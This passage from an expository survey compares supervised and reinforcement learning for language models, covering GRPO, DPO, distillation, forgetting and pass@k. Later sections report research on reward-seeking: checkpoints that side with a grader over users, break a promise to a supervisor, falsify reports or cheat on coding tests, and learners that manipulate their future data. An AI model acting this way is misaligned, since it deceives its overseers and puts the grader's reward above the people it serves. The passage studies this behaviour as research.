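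*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a larger gap between GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task. Both methods used Qwen3-4B-Base, the same prompts and the same verifier. GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points across three sets of prompts, even though it used a single recipe and rejection sampling had 27 tuning runs. Rejection sampling hardly improved on the untrained model, partly because easy problems supplied most of the correct answers. On the mixed set of prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept came from hard problems.

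Chaudhry's main version sampled answers only once, from the untrained model, whereas RAFT kept generating new ones during training. To test whether this mattered, Chaudhry ran three rounds of sampling and training, which recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Fresh samples therefore help, but the source of the other 7.7 points is unclear, because GRPO used failures as well as successes and sampled from an updated model 300 times instead of three.

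### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses in which a person or a model has picked the better one. If p₀ is the starting model's probability, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

margin = ln [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − ln [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Lowering the loss moves the weights in the direction

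β × (1 − σ) × [∇ ln p(preferred) − ∇ ln p(rejected)]

The preferred response therefore becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. At the start, both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and σ is 0.5, so with β = 0.1 the weight on the update is 0.05. Once the margin reaches 30, σ is about 0.95 and the weight is about 0.005, so pairs the model already separates well have little further effect.

The feedback in direct preference optimization (DPO) is evaluative, because a comparison doesn't show what the best response would have been. But DPO trains the model with the gradient of an ordinary loss. The person's verdict has no derivative and only determines which response the loss treats as preferred. DPO therefore uses the derivative of "the evaluation" if that means the loss, but not if it means the verdict. Training on filtered answers has the same ambiguity.

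DPO can also train on new pairs sampled from the current model. Xiong and colleagues tested this iterative version on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it averaged 48.8%, the lowest of the methods they compared.

### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position.

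Suppose a student has the probabilities from the four-token example and a teacher gives "blue" 0.7 and each of the others 0.1:

| Token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher/student) | Average push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.95 | 0.28 |
| grey | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.03 |
| red | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.08 |
| loud | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 | −0.22 |

*Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to train on this feedback. The first samples a token, uses ln(teacher/student) as its advantage, and applies the score-function gradient. The second differentiates a loss called the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here the loss is the average of ln(student/teacher), weighted by the student's probabilities, which is 0.83. The first method gives the pushes in the last column only on average over many samples, whereas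 the second can compute them exactly from all four probabilities. "Grey" rises slightly even though its advantage is negative, because the average advantage is lower still, at −0.83.

This equality applies to a single position with the preceding text fixed. Over a whole answer, an early token also affects how closely the student and teacher will agree at later positions. Han and colleagues' formula omits this effect and credits each token only for its own position.

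A teacher's feedback is much more detailed than a verifier's, but it isn't always better. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4-billion-weight teacher, on-policy distillation averaged 47.7% on four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 51.6%. Adding the two losses gave 51.4%. Han and colleagues instead used the teacher only on problems that the student failed in all eight attempts, where GRPO has no signal. They also restricted the teacher's feedback to the most informative tokens and added supervised training on the teacher's correct solutions to those problems. Together, these changes raised the average to 55.4%.

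### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

The penalty that keeps a policy close to a frozen copy of the starting model is usually the same KL divergence used in on-policy distillation, with the frozen copy as the teacher. Like the distillation loss, it has a differentiable form and a sampled form.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, start from a general rule for an evaluation f that may itself depend on the weights:

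gradient of the average of f = average of [f ∇ ln p + ∇f]

A verifier's reward doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇f is zero and only the score-function term remains. For the drift penalty, f is ln(p/p₀) and ∇f is ∇ ln p, which averages to zero over the model's samples, so the average gradient again comes entirely from the score-function term. If an engineer samples tokens, writes ln(p/p₀) into the loss and runs backpropagation, the result includes only ∇f, so the penalty adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average.

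PPO implementations avoid this mistake by including the penalty in the reward. GRPO puts it in the loss instead and estimates it from each sampled token as

p₀/p − ln(p₀/p) − 1

This expression averages to the correct KL divergence. But Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits the importance weight needed when the samples come from an older version of the model. The omission matters even for the first update, when the weight equals 1, because the weight's derivative isn't zero. Without the weight, the gradient is that of a different penalty, the "forward" KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's probabilities instead of the current model's.

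The two penalties can differ greatly in strength. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training has lowered the probability of one of them from 0.4 to 0.001. The intended penalty pushes that token's logit up by 0.0065, while the forward version pushes it up by 0.399, about 60 times as much. If the reward is always zero, minimizing the forward version is the same as supervised training on text sampled from the older model. One term of GRPO's loss can therefore act as supervised training within a reinforcement learning method.

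### Reinforcement learning as a pretraining objective

Reinforcement pretraining uses ordinary documents but turns each next-token prediction into a small reasoning problem. The model reads the preceding text, writes out its reasoning and then predicts the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the document and 0 otherwise.

Without the reasoning, this method would be DFT with added noise. The average update would be the next-token update multiplied by the probability of the true token, and calculating it directly from the text would take less computation and be more precise. Reinforcement learning is necessary only because of the reasoning, since the document doesn't contain the thoughts that would have led to the right word.

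Another version rewards the reasoning with the log-probability that the model then assigns to the true token. Suppose one line of reasoning raises the probability of "blue" to 0.5 and another leaves it at 0.1. The rewards are −0.69 and −2.30, so with their average as the baseline, the advantages are about +0.8 and −0.8. Both terms of the general rule matter here, so a single update can combine the two kinds of gradient. The score-function term trains the reasoning, and ∇f is the ordinary next-token gradient for the final prediction.

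High compute requirements limit the use of reinforcement pretraining, which has to generate at least one rollout for every prediction it trains instead of processing a whole passage in one pass.

### Testing the three dividing lines

These methods make it possible to test the derivative, coverage and the source of the samples separately. Coverage originally meant whether the feedback applies to outputs that the learner did not produce, but in DPO another model may have written both responses. Coverage is better defined as whether the feedback gives information about outputs other than the ones it scores.

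| Method | Uses the evaluation's derivative | Covers more than the scored outputs | Samples from the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DFT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on own correct answers | Loss yes, verdict no | No | At first |
| DPO | Loss yes, verdict no | No | Only in the iterative version |
| On-policy distillation | Either | Yes | Yes |
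| Drift penalty | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement pretraining with a match reward | No | The text does, the reward doesn't | Yes |
| GRPO with a verifier | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies on next-token loss | No | Yes | No |

If methods are classified by whether they use the derivative of the evaluation, evolution strategies applied to text, as in EGGROLL's pretraining run, belong with GRPO rather than with ordinary pretraining. The two versions of on-policy distillation fall into different categories, even though they follow the same average gradient and differ only in noise. DPO and training on filtered answers can't be clearly classified until someone specifies which evaluation counts.

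Classifying methods by coverage works better for those cases. It groups evolution strategies on text with pretraining and DPO with GRPO, and it treats both forms of distillation alike. But it also places on-policy distillation with pretraining, even though the student generates its own training text and receives feedback on its own mistakes. Reinforcement pretraining is also hard to classify. The document contains the right token, but the reward indicates only whether the guess was right, so the classification depends on whether coverage refers to the data or to the information used in the update.

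Classifying methods by the source of their samples separates on-policy distillation from pretraining, but groups it with GRPO, where a whole answer may receive a single pass or fail. It also groups ordinary DPO with pretraining, even though DPO learns from judgments of answers and pretraining learns from correct answers. The distinction is also inexact, because GRPO's samples become slightly outdated after the first update from each batch.

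Training on a file of correct solutions shows most clearly why supervised and reinforcement learning are hard to separate. If an expert wrote the solutions, the training is supervised learning. If the current model wrote them and a verifier selected them, the first update is a policy gradient. The text and the update are identical in both cases. The difference is how the file was made and whether the next file will depend on what the model has just learned.

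### One formula and its limits

Lv and colleagues conclude from the similarities between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that both are instances of one optimization process. In their formula, every update multiplies the gradient of an output's probability by an advantage and divides the result by a reference probability. A rule such as PPO's clipping sometimes sets the update to zero. Supervised fine-tuning uses an advantage of 1 and divides by the output's current probability. GRPO uses its group advantage and divides by the output's probability at the time of sampling.

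They also derive both updates from one objective, which rewards success and penalizes distance from the demonstrations. Its gradient is a policy gradient on the model's own samples plus a supervised gradient on the demonstrations. Their training method switches between the two according to how often the model succeeds, and with Qwen2.5-Math-7B it beat their strongest baseline by 7 points on the 2024 AIME. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behavior. They then use the inferred token-level rewards to train the model further.

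These results show that the two gradients can be combined in one training run. They are weaker evidence that there is only one kind of learning, because almost any update fits a formula with freely chosen weights. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the components of the logit gradient of any loss on those probabilities add up to zero. With four tokens, weighted sums of the four log-probability gradients can produce any four numbers that add up to zero. The shared formula is therefore largely a property of softmax. It also leaves out methods that don't work through the probabilities of outputs, such as evolution strategies and the pathwise gradients used for image models.

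The formula also doesn't show how hard it can be to obtain the samples. It treats supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient in which the model must reproduce the reference response by chance. The average update is the same, but a model that relied on its own samples would almost never generate a long reference response, so it would almost never receive the update. The dataset, which the formula includes only as a weight, avoids this problem by supplying the response directly.

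Developers can also choose the text and its weight separately. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train on expert solutions but multiply the loss on each problem by the model's current failure rate, estimated from two attempts, so the expert text determines the direction of the update and the model's own results determine its size. They derive the weight from a policy gradient but acknowledge that the link isn't an algebraic identity, because they replace the model's correct samples with expert text. On the MATH-500 benchmark, supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4% and GRPO raised it to 59.4%.

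## Whether the two kinds of feedback produce different models

Two training methods can follow the same formula and still produce different models. In theory, a major difference should arise because a reward can credit an output for what happens after it, while a next-token loss cannot. Researchers have also compared trained models directly, measuring what they forget, how many of their weights change, which problems they can solve and how they respond to claims about their grader. Many of these comparisons change the estimator, the kind of feedback and the source of the samples at once, so finding the cause of a difference takes further experiments.

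### Learning to predict and learning to act

Abram Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, argues that prediction and action differ in how a learner finds out which way to change. Any learner needs an update, a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. Prediction gets its updates "for free" because whatever happened is the right answer, and the learner can move its prediction towards it.

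A learner that chooses actions has to solve the credit assignment problem, and it also doesn't know what feedback other actions would have brought. If a company earns $100,000 in a quarter, that alone doesn't show whether the chief executive deserves a bonus. In a part of the essay he describes as conjecture, Demski concludes that learning to act has to get its gradients from learning to predict. He calls the missing gradient the "gradient gap". Actor-critic methods fill it by training the policy on a critic's predictions.

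He also concedes that policy gradients are a problem for the argument. They credit every earlier action with the reward, but the mistakes cancel on average. He thinks this makes the estimate much noisier and probably requires assuming that the learner keeps returning to the same situations.

Language-model training can usually meet that assumption, because GRPO can start from the same prompt 64 times. An agent that learns from a single business negotiation cannot replay it. For current training on prompts, then, policy gradients can close the gradient gap with enough samples, so the gap mainly affects how many samples training needs.

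### An answer that affects a later task

A small example isolates one difference between the two kinds of feedback, learning from consequences. A model first answers A or B. The correct answer is A with probability 0.6, and answering correctly earns 1. The model then earns another 1 if it succeeds at a later task, which it does with probability 0.5 if it answered A and 0.9 if it answered B.

Let q be the probability the model gives to A. Under the next-token loss, the average derivative for A's logit is q − 0.6, so training settles at q = 0.6. The later task doesn't affect this derivative. If the training text also recorded how the later task turned out, the model would learn that success is more common after B, but this wouldn't change its first answer, because under teacher forcing the later text follows the answer in the document, regardless of which answer the model would have given.

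With a reward for the total, the two answers earn on average:

A: 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

B: 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3

The derivative of the average total with respect to A's logit is −0.2 × q(1 − q). This is negative for every q between 0 and 1, so training keeps moving towards B, even though B is more often the wrong answer to the first question.

Using a reward isn't enough to cause this. If the reward covered only the first guess, A would earn 0.6 and B would earn 0.4, and training would move towards always answering A:

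| Training signal | Where the probability of A ends up |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss on the first answer | 0.6 |
| Reward for the first guess only | Approaches 1 |
| Reward for the first guess and the later task | Approaches 0 |

The outcome doesn't depend on the estimator either. Evolution strategies would settle near 0.6 if they used the next-token loss as the fitness, and would move towards B if they used the total reward.

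The move to B requires feedback that depends on the chosen answer's later effects and a training method that gives the answer credit for them. Training on the model's own samples is not enough. For example, on-policy distillation, in the form described earlier, trains on the student's text but credits each token only for agreeing with the teacher at that position. The model's own samples are also not necessary, since a learner could discover B's advantage from records of other people's choices and their results.

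### Whether a predictor could still pursue its loss

The example shows which outputs the next-token loss favors, but not what kind of network will produce them. A network could in principle come to aim for a low recorded loss, meaning the number stored in the training computer, instead of accurate predictions. Both aims lead to the same outputs until the network gets a chance to alter the record or the text it will be scored on.

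One reply is that aiming at a stored number requires a detailed model of the training computer, while a simpler aim would produce almost the same predictions. But where the labels contain errors, a network aiming at the stored number would predict the errors too, so a network with the simpler aim might do slightly worse. Long training on varied data could therefore favor the more complicated aim.

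A stronger reply is that a loss computed on shared text gives no advantage to a predictor that manipulates the text. Suppose one predictor gives answer A its true probability of 0.6, while another gives it only 0.1 because this makes later text easier to predict. The first has an average loss of 0.67 on the answer, and the second has a loss of 1.42. The later text becomes easier for both, so the second predictor has a higher loss on the answer and gains no advantage on the later text. Training should remove manipulation that raises the loss in this way. This doesn't rule out a network that manipulates only when doing so doesn't raise its loss, or only after training has ended.

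#### Retraining on text that the model influenced

Predictions can also change the data used for later training. For example, a traffic forecast can send drivers onto other roads, and a language model's answers can end up on web pages that developers collect to train the next model. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Suppose readers partly copy the model's answers, so the next dataset contains A with probability 0.3 + 0.5q, where q is the probability the current model gives A. If the first model gives A a probability of 0.2, successive rounds of retraining raise it to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, and it approaches 0.6. At 0.6 the model matches the data its answers helped produce, and its average loss is 0.673.

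A less accurate model could have a lower loss. If the model gave A a probability of 0.82, the next dataset would contain A 71% of the time, and the same model's loss on that dataset would be about 0.638. The model's prediction is too high, but it makes the text more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this outcome, because each round treats the dataset as fixed, so the gradient doesn't include the model's effect on its future data.

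Selection can provide that credit. If developers tried several models, let each influence its own readers, and kept the one with the lowest later loss, they would favor the model at 0.82. Selecting the text can have a similar effect, as in Corrêa and colleagues' argument about people who publish only the AI outputs that worked.

#### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if some behavior would improve a learner's performance but the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there.

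In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step. Under squared-error loss, predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes the other number's entire variance from the next step's loss. The learner trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it did not raise its predictions to reduce later loss.

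Adding population-based training changed the results. This method runs several learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the step size. With this outer loop, learners often failed the test, even though each still used the same loss and gradient descent. The outer loop compared learners after their earlier predictions had changed the later data, so it could favor those that had made their own task easier.

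In a simulated news service, population-based training also made recommenders change users' interests faster and more. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its environment easier, another learner would benefit. This method, which applies the shared-text argument, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

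The behavior a training procedure favors therefore depends on how developers choose between trained models, as well as on the estimator and the loss inside each learner. Picking one of a few finished language models by its test scores is a much weaker form of selection than population-based training, but it can also favor behavior that no gradient step reinforced.

#### Agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a reinforcement-learning system can have a minimal form of agency because it can learn to choose outputs for what they contribute over a whole period of interaction with an environment. An image classifier learns only to match each image to its label, and its answer doesn't affect the next image. In the example with A and B, only training on the total makes the model answer B because of what B leads to.

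A critic could object that agency should depend on what a system does now, not on how it was trained. Developers could fine-tune a second model on the answers of the model that learned to choose B, and the second model would also choose B without receiving a reward. Butlin's side can reply that the second model copies a choice that the first model learned from consequences. But once training ends, both models have fixed weights, and neither would switch to A if the later task changed. The two sides disagree about whether the reason a system acquired its behavior is part of what makes it an agent, and comparing the two models' outputs cannot settle that.

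### What models forget

Training on a new task often damages a model's older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

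In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping older abilities. With GRPO, scores on older benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most sharply for the models trained on mathematics.

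They tested four training objectives on the chemistry questions to find the cause. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO, and the wrong answers used to train with it came from another model.

| Objective | Samples from the current model | Trains against wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | High |
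| SimPO | No | Yes | High |

This pattern is due to the source of the samples, not to training against wrong answers. The two middle rows are especially useful evidence because both methods train only on correct answers and differ mainly in whether the current model wrote the answers.

#### Staying close to the starting model

On-policy training tends to find a solution near the starting model. Suppose answers X and Y are correct and Z is wrong, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Discarding the wrong samples leaves X 75% of the time and Y 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, the one this filtering produces has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, which is 0.22 in this example. A model that perfectly fitted a supervised dataset containing only Y would be no more accurate, but its divergence would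 be 1.61.

They also prove that policy gradients lead to the nearest solution, but their proof models training as repeated filtering and refitting. Small gradient steps on the logits favor the more common correct answer more than the nearest solution does. In this example, following the exact reward gradient until the model is 99% accurate gives X about 90% and Y about 9%. The divergence is then 0.27, above the minimum but far below 1.61.

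A smaller experiment tested whether staying close to the starting model was enough to reduce forgetting. A network learned to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, and the researchers measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. They also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

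On-policy sampling is therefore only one way to prevent forgetting. Forgetting depends more directly on how far the training targets move the model from its existing behavior.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. Models trained with GRPO forgot less than models given supervised training, whether on answers from a larger Llama model or on correct answers that the starting model had written.

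That second comparison shows that samples collected once, before training, are not enough. Generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step. Removing GRPO's drift penalty made little difference in most settings.

Chen and colleagues also explain why this result can seem surprising. Supervised training tries to cover every answer in its data, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on a few, so one might expect reinforcement learning to lose more of the old behavior. In a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve, learning the new behavior removed 70% of the overlap with the old behavior under reinforcement learning, compared with 64% under the supervised objective. When the policy had two bell curves, one of which already covered the old behavior, reinforcement learning could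 move the other curve and leave the old one largely intact, while the supervised objective reduced the overlap by 12%.

The estimator may matter as well, since some of the disputed experiments described earlier found more forgetting with evolution strategies than with GRPO.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after fine-tuning, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. After more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights in DeepSeek's R1-Zero were unchanged.

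The changed weights were spread through almost every layer. When the researchers repeated two training runs but updated only those weights, the new models performed as well as the originals or slightly better. About 60% of the changed weights were the same in two runs with different random seeds, compared with 37% expected by chance.

They attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training on text close to what the model would write. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. A drift penalty made little difference to GRPO, which left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. This evidence suggests that the source of the samples matters more than the kind of feedback, since supervised training could change few weights or many.

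But much of the sparsity in the updates comes from rounding. These models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. When Shenfeld and colleagues used a 32-bit format instead, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why about 99% of the weights look unchanged after rounding at each step of GRPO, even though about 99% receive a nonzero gradient. A BF16 weight of 0.02 changes only if the update exceeds roughly 0.02/256, or 0.00008. With a typical reinforcement-learning step size of 0.000003, the usual optimizer moves a weight by about 0.000003, which is 26 times too small. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small changes can accumulate until they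 are large enough to change the BF16 weights.

Supervised fine-tuning often uses larger steps. Chen and colleagues used a default step size of 0.0001 in their supervised runs, which would be large enough to change this weight in one step. Public models can differ in both step size and training data, so comparing them can't show how much of the sparsity comes from each.

Rounding may not explain which weights change. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that the weights changed by reinforcement learning tend to overlap less than chance would predict with those most important to the main directions of the pretrained weight matrices. According to the paper, low precision makes this pattern more visible but does not cause it. The number of weights that appear unchanged is therefore weak evidence for a separate kind of learning, although the pattern of changes may still reveal a difference.

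### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that the model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it already solved sometimes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, the proportion of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, to distinguish the two.

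Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 1%. Reinforcement learning raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0%. The average score for a single attempt, pass@1, rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the second problem, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

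Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. The base models also gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability.

Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, so the details of the estimator don't seem to be the cause. Distillation from a stronger teacher did expand the range of problems a model could solve. This suggests that the source of the samples is the main limit, because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never write. However, distillation also replaces evaluative feedback with instructive feedback, so the comparison changes both the source of the samples and the kind of feedback.

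#### Later replies

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* measures the total number of solvable problems, which can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked each problem and found that, during training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But even more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Restricting updates to a group of problems that were hard for the starting model raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

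Results also vary with the benchmark. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning improved results on AIME competition problems for every number of attempts up to 1,024. On the easier MATH-500, the starting model did better than the trained one when both had many attempts. A model whose training kept generating varied problems outperformed both.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the base model. Reinforcement learning mostly makes success more reliable on problems the model can already solve, but it may produce new behavior on problems slightly too hard for it. The answer also depends on what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 90%, the base model could already produce the solution, but a user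 would almost never have seen it.

#### The chess experiments

Chess makes it easier to see what each stage of training contributes, because researchers can control the pretraining data and check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning written as possible continuations of the game, and trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. The model received a reward of 1 for a puzzle only if it found every correct move.

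Lower pretraining loss predicted better puzzle performance after reinforcement learning. At a fixed amount of reinforcement-learning compute, the rank correlation between the two had an absolute value of 0.93 to 0.99, and it was strongest with the most compute. Models trained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion weights, pretrained mainly on mathematics, showed the same relationships.

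For a given model size, success on a single attempt was highest when almost all of a small computing budget went to pretraining. As the budget increased, the best share for reinforcement learning grew, rising from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped the larger models little, and additional pretraining often helped more.

Shen and colleagues also examined how the probabilities of individual moves changed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones, which helps explain why success over many attempts barely improved.

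These results are consistent with both sides of the debate. A move that looks almost absent, with a probability of 4%, would still appear at least once in 93% of groups of 64 samples, often enough for a reward to reinforce it. The source of the samples again explains much of the result, because pretraining determines which good moves the model can find. It doesn't explain why wrong moves also gain probability. Updates from puzzles the model solves may carry over to positions where the same habits fail.

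### Siding with the grader

A reward can also affect what a model's behavior depends on. If a grader rewards what developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to follow the developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models had learned about the grader.

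They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that favors double quotation marks in code and company leaders who favor single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave. If the two copies then write code differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference has more influence.

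The documents must give the grader and users opposing preferences, because if they described only the grader, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style assuming that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, company leadership or invented European laws. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

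A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so after training on each set of documents:

| Checkpoint | Grader favors finishing the task, leadership favors honesty | Grader favors honesty, leadership favors finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
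| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint could therefore be very honest or very dishonest, depending on which behavior it had learned the grader would reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The corresponding shifts for Kimi K2.5, another open model, were 15 and 2 points.

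Evaluative feedback is the most likely explanation for the trend in o3. The grader's verdict determined the reward, so any tendency to anticipate that verdict could help the model across many tasks. But the run also trained the model on its own samples, and the researchers had no supervised run of the same length for comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of feedback from the effect of the source of the samples.

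Supervised training can produce the same tendency to please graders if the data contain it. To check their method, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b act on behalf of a grader, kept the responses that matched the grader's wishes, and removed the instruction from the model's written reasoning. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these examples, and the resulting model favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points in one test of coding style. The researchers had deliberately put this behavior into the training data, whereas in the o3 run the tendency grew without anyone writing such examples.

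## Whether "evolution" and "conditioning" are good names for training methods

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and that some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Operant conditioning takes place within one animal's life. The animal does something, a consequence follows, and the animal then does it more or less often. Psychologists say the animal "emits" the behavior because nothing triggers it automatically, whereas food in a dog's mouth automatically triggers saliva. Skinner's rats, for example, emitted lever presses, and the consequence was food.

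Evolution changes the makeup of a population, while conditioning changes an individual. These definitions are narrow enough to check whether a training method fits them, although people often use the names more loosely.

### The case for "evolution"

Buckman bases the comparison on the pace of learning. Evolution took billions of years to shape the human genome, but a person can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples. Similarly, training a language model takes far more text than anyone could read, but the finished model can pick up a new task from its prompt. Both evolution and training can also destroy old abilities while adding new ones. Buckman admits that the match is imperfect, because large models have more weights than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn.

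None of these similarities depends on the kind of feedback. Buckman groups pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with evolution because all three change the weights slowly and need a lot of data.

His contrast between evolution and learning is also less sharp in biology. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treat selection as a learning process in which a population gains information about its environment. They measure its inefficiency with "regret", a concept from learning theory, and check their results against experiments with bacteria. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that evolutionary dynamics can plausibly operate inside a brain during a single lifetime.

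Another argument for "evolution" is that a language model normally doesn't receive its reward as an input, because only the training software uses it. Some writers therefore compare reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Later generations sit on command even though no dog was ever given a treat.

The dog-breeding comparison correctly separates being shaped by a reward from receiving one, but it leaves out backpropagation. A breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas training software computes how every weight affected the probability of the answer. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who worked out which connections in one dog's brain made sitting more likely, then strengthened them.

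### Small mutations and the gradient

Mathematically, evolution and gradient descent also take approximately the same steps under certain conditions, because selection among small random mutations moves a population along the gradient of fitness.

Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1.1 and the other half has 0.9, because mutations have moved them equally far from an ancestor at 1. An individual with value w leaves an average of 10 − w² offspring, so the two groups leave 8.79 and 9.19 each. If offspring inherit their parent's value exactly, the next generation's average is

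(8.79 × 1.1 + 9.19 × 0.9) / (8.79 + 9.19) = 0.9978

Selection has moved the average by −0.0022. The general formula gives the same answer:

average change ≈ variance of the mutations × slope of fitness / average fitness = 0.01 × (−2) / 9 = −0.0022

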